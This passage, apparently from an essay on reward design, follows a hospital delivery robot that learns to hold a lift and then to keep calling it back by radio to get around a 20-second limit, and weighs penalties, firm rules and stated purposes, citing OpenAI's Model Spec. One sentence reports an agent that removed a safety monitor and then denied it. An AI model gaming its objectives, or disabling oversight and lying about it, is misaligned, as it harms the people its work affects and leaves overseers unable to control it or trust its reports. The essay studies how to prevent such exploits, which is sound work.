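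Obstacle analysis of the delivery goal could not have found this, because holding the lift helps the delivery. The team also checks the simulator against the real lift and confirms that the hospital's doors do stay open when something is in the way.

To classify the exploit, the team asks the same three people about holds of ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes. Each person gets the questions in a different order and answers some of them again a week later. Everyone accepts ten seconds and immediately rejects ten minutes, which fits what they wrote about doorways. The porter accepts one minute because loading a trolley can take that long, the nurse objects, and the designer gives a different answer the second time. The ten-minute hold is therefore an unforeseen case, and the one-minute hold is undecided.

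An obvious repair is a penalty of c points for each minute the robot holds the door. If the robot can predict when the next parcel will arrive, it will hold the lift whenever the wait is shorter than

3/c minutes

With c at 1, it will hold the lift for up to three minutes, and with c at 6, for up to 30 seconds. Whoever picks c settles the undecided case, and may well not realise that it was open to discussion.

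The team could instead replace the goal of speed with punctuality, giving the robot 30 points if the medicine arrives before the patient's dose is due and nothing if it is late. This is closer to what the wards need and removes much of the incentive to rush past people, so the rule of thumb about removing several obstacles at once favours it. But it may leave the incentive to hold the lift unchanged. If waiting for the lift would make one parcel in ten late, holding it saves 30 points one time in ten, or three points per trip on average, the same as before.

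So the team adopts the punctuality reward and also prevents the long hold directly. A separate controller, which training cannot change, moves the robot out of any lift doorway after a time limit. The hospital sets the limit at 20 seconds for now.

The team retests with the original 20 situations, the desk and the lift, and adds some situations it had kept aside, such as a night when one of the lifts is out of service. It also trains a robot with a second learning algorithm. This robot leaves the doorway after 20 seconds but immediately calls the lift back by radio, and does this repeatedly, so the lift hardly ever leaves the basement. The three reviewers reject this at once. The team changes the lift so that it accepts calls from the robot only when there is a parcel on board. It then reruns all the tests, including some of good behaviour that the new limits might have blocked, such as a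 robot holding the door for a porter with a trolley.

The log entry for the 20-second limit might read: "Loading takes about 15 seconds. Porter wanted 60, nurse wanted 10. Hospital manager decided. 70 percent sure. Review in three months." Mohanani and colleagues suggested recording confidence this way for software requirements. Without the entry, someone who found the number 20 in the code a year later couldn't tell whether it was a safety rule, a compromise or a guess.

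The team had agreed at the start to stop once each algorithm had run for 300 simulated shifts in a row without a new exploit. If exploits occurred independently in 1 percent of shifts, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). This result applies only to the trained robots in those tests and the kind of shift the simulator produces, so the team has to start again if it changes the algorithm or the robot moves to another building. Van Lamsweerde and Letier would also let the team stop when the remaining obstacles are acceptable, which depends on how much harm they do as well as how often they occur.

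A robot that once in a hundred shifts kept a resuscitation team from using the lift would be intolerable. Showing by observation that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 shifts without an incident. It is far easier to give the team a key that overrides the robot.

### When to state a purpose

By now the robot has one rule about scans, another about doorways and a third about radio calls. The last two were both added so that the robot wouldn't keep people from using the lift. When the same reason appears in several log entries, the designer has probably found a purpose worth stating, and it may cover the next exploit as well.

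A language model can read a statement of purpose, which an ordinary reward-trained robot can't. OpenAI has moved towards stating purposes in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company wants its models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. It also retired most of its detailed rules about style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

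OpenAI's new document warns against two opposite mistakes. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it says that a model that sticks to the literal wording of its instructions will let people down in situations nobody had foreseen. The other mistake is for the model to decide for itself what somebody "really" wants, which replaces their judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

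Asking is generally sensible when a case is undecided. A model that understands why the hospital limits lift-holding could work out that calling the lift back every 20 seconds defeats the purpose. But it couldn't work out whether a one-minute hold is acceptable, because the people who set the purpose hadn't decided, so it should ask them.

OpenAI has kept firm rules. Mowshowitz reports that the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are unchanged. He considers the document as a whole to still be a set of rules and principles of action, whereas Anthropic's equivalent emphasizes character. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, while firm limits apply where people need protection.

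There is a good case for firm rules. People can predict what a rule requires, and they can often check a record to see whether a system broke it. Somebody has to interpret a purpose, and if a model does this during training, the agent can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as the models trained on rubrics did. A capable model may also interpret the purpose in a way that permits what it was already going to do. Constantin mentions an incident that OpenAI disclosed a week before the new Spec, in which an agent got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. A rule against touching the monitor needs very little interpretation, and file permissions that prevent the agent from touching it need even less.

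Firm rules, by contrast, fail by applying to cases they weren't meant for, as when a ban on vehicles in a park covers a child's toy car. A robot that leaves the doorway after exactly 20 seconds will let the door close on a porter who is halfway through it with a bed. Firm rules therefore suit cases where a single failure would be very harmful, a breach is easy to recognise and exceptions are rare. They are a good fit for keeping clear of the resuscitation team, which meets all three conditions, but not for sharing a lift politely, which meets none.

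Stating a purpose also requires good examples. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when values conflict. The hospital could make the same mistake by illustrating its purpose with the ten-minute hold, which nobody would defend. Ruling on the one-minute hold and explaining why would be much more informative.

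The reorganisation is not yet evidence that purposes work better than rules. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is still exploring training methods to teach the values and says its models do not fully reflect the Spec. Nobody has published an experiment that trains one version of a model on a list of rules and another version on the purpose behind them, then tests both on the same new loopholes, though such an experiment seems quite feasible.

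### Who should decide?

When the behaviour affects only the designer, as with the robot that tidied away a jigsaw, the designer can decide and can change the decision later. But holding a hospital lift affects patients, visitors and staff, most of whom will never meet the designer. The designer is also likely to favour whatever limit is easiest to train.

A vote would not be much better. Suppose five of the 200 people who use the lift each day are in wheelchairs. Most of the others could take the stairs, so a majority might accept a one-minute hold that mainly inconveniences the five.

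Van Lamsweerde and Letier leave the choice between resolutions to the people with a stake in the system, but don't explain what to do if those people disagree. The curators of EverydayBench had to reach consensus. That works reasonably well for judging trip plans, where a bad compromise does little harm. In a hospital, requiring consensus would give every participant a veto, and the robot would keep behaving as before until they all agreed.

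OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI has also asked the public where they disagree with this balance. Layered authority works well when each person's choices mostly affect that person, but badly for a lift shared by several wards, because a ward that could set its own limit would be using up other people's time.

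The hospital's management should therefore make the decision, because it is responsible for everyone affected. Before deciding, managers should hear from the people who would be worse off, especially anyone who can't use the stairs. The designer should explain the effects of each limit, such as how many doses would arrive late with a limit of 10, 20 or 60 seconds. The log should include who disagreed and why, so that a later reviewer doesn't mistake a close decision for a unanimous one.

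Until the manager decides, the robot should use a short limit, since a few late deliveries of routine supplies are easier to fix than a patient stuck on the wrong floor. Staff could carry urgent medicines by hand in the meantime.

At the three-month review, people may approve of the robot holding the lift for 20 seconds mainly because they are used to it. The hospital could try 10 seconds for a week and 40 seconds for another week before asking them again.
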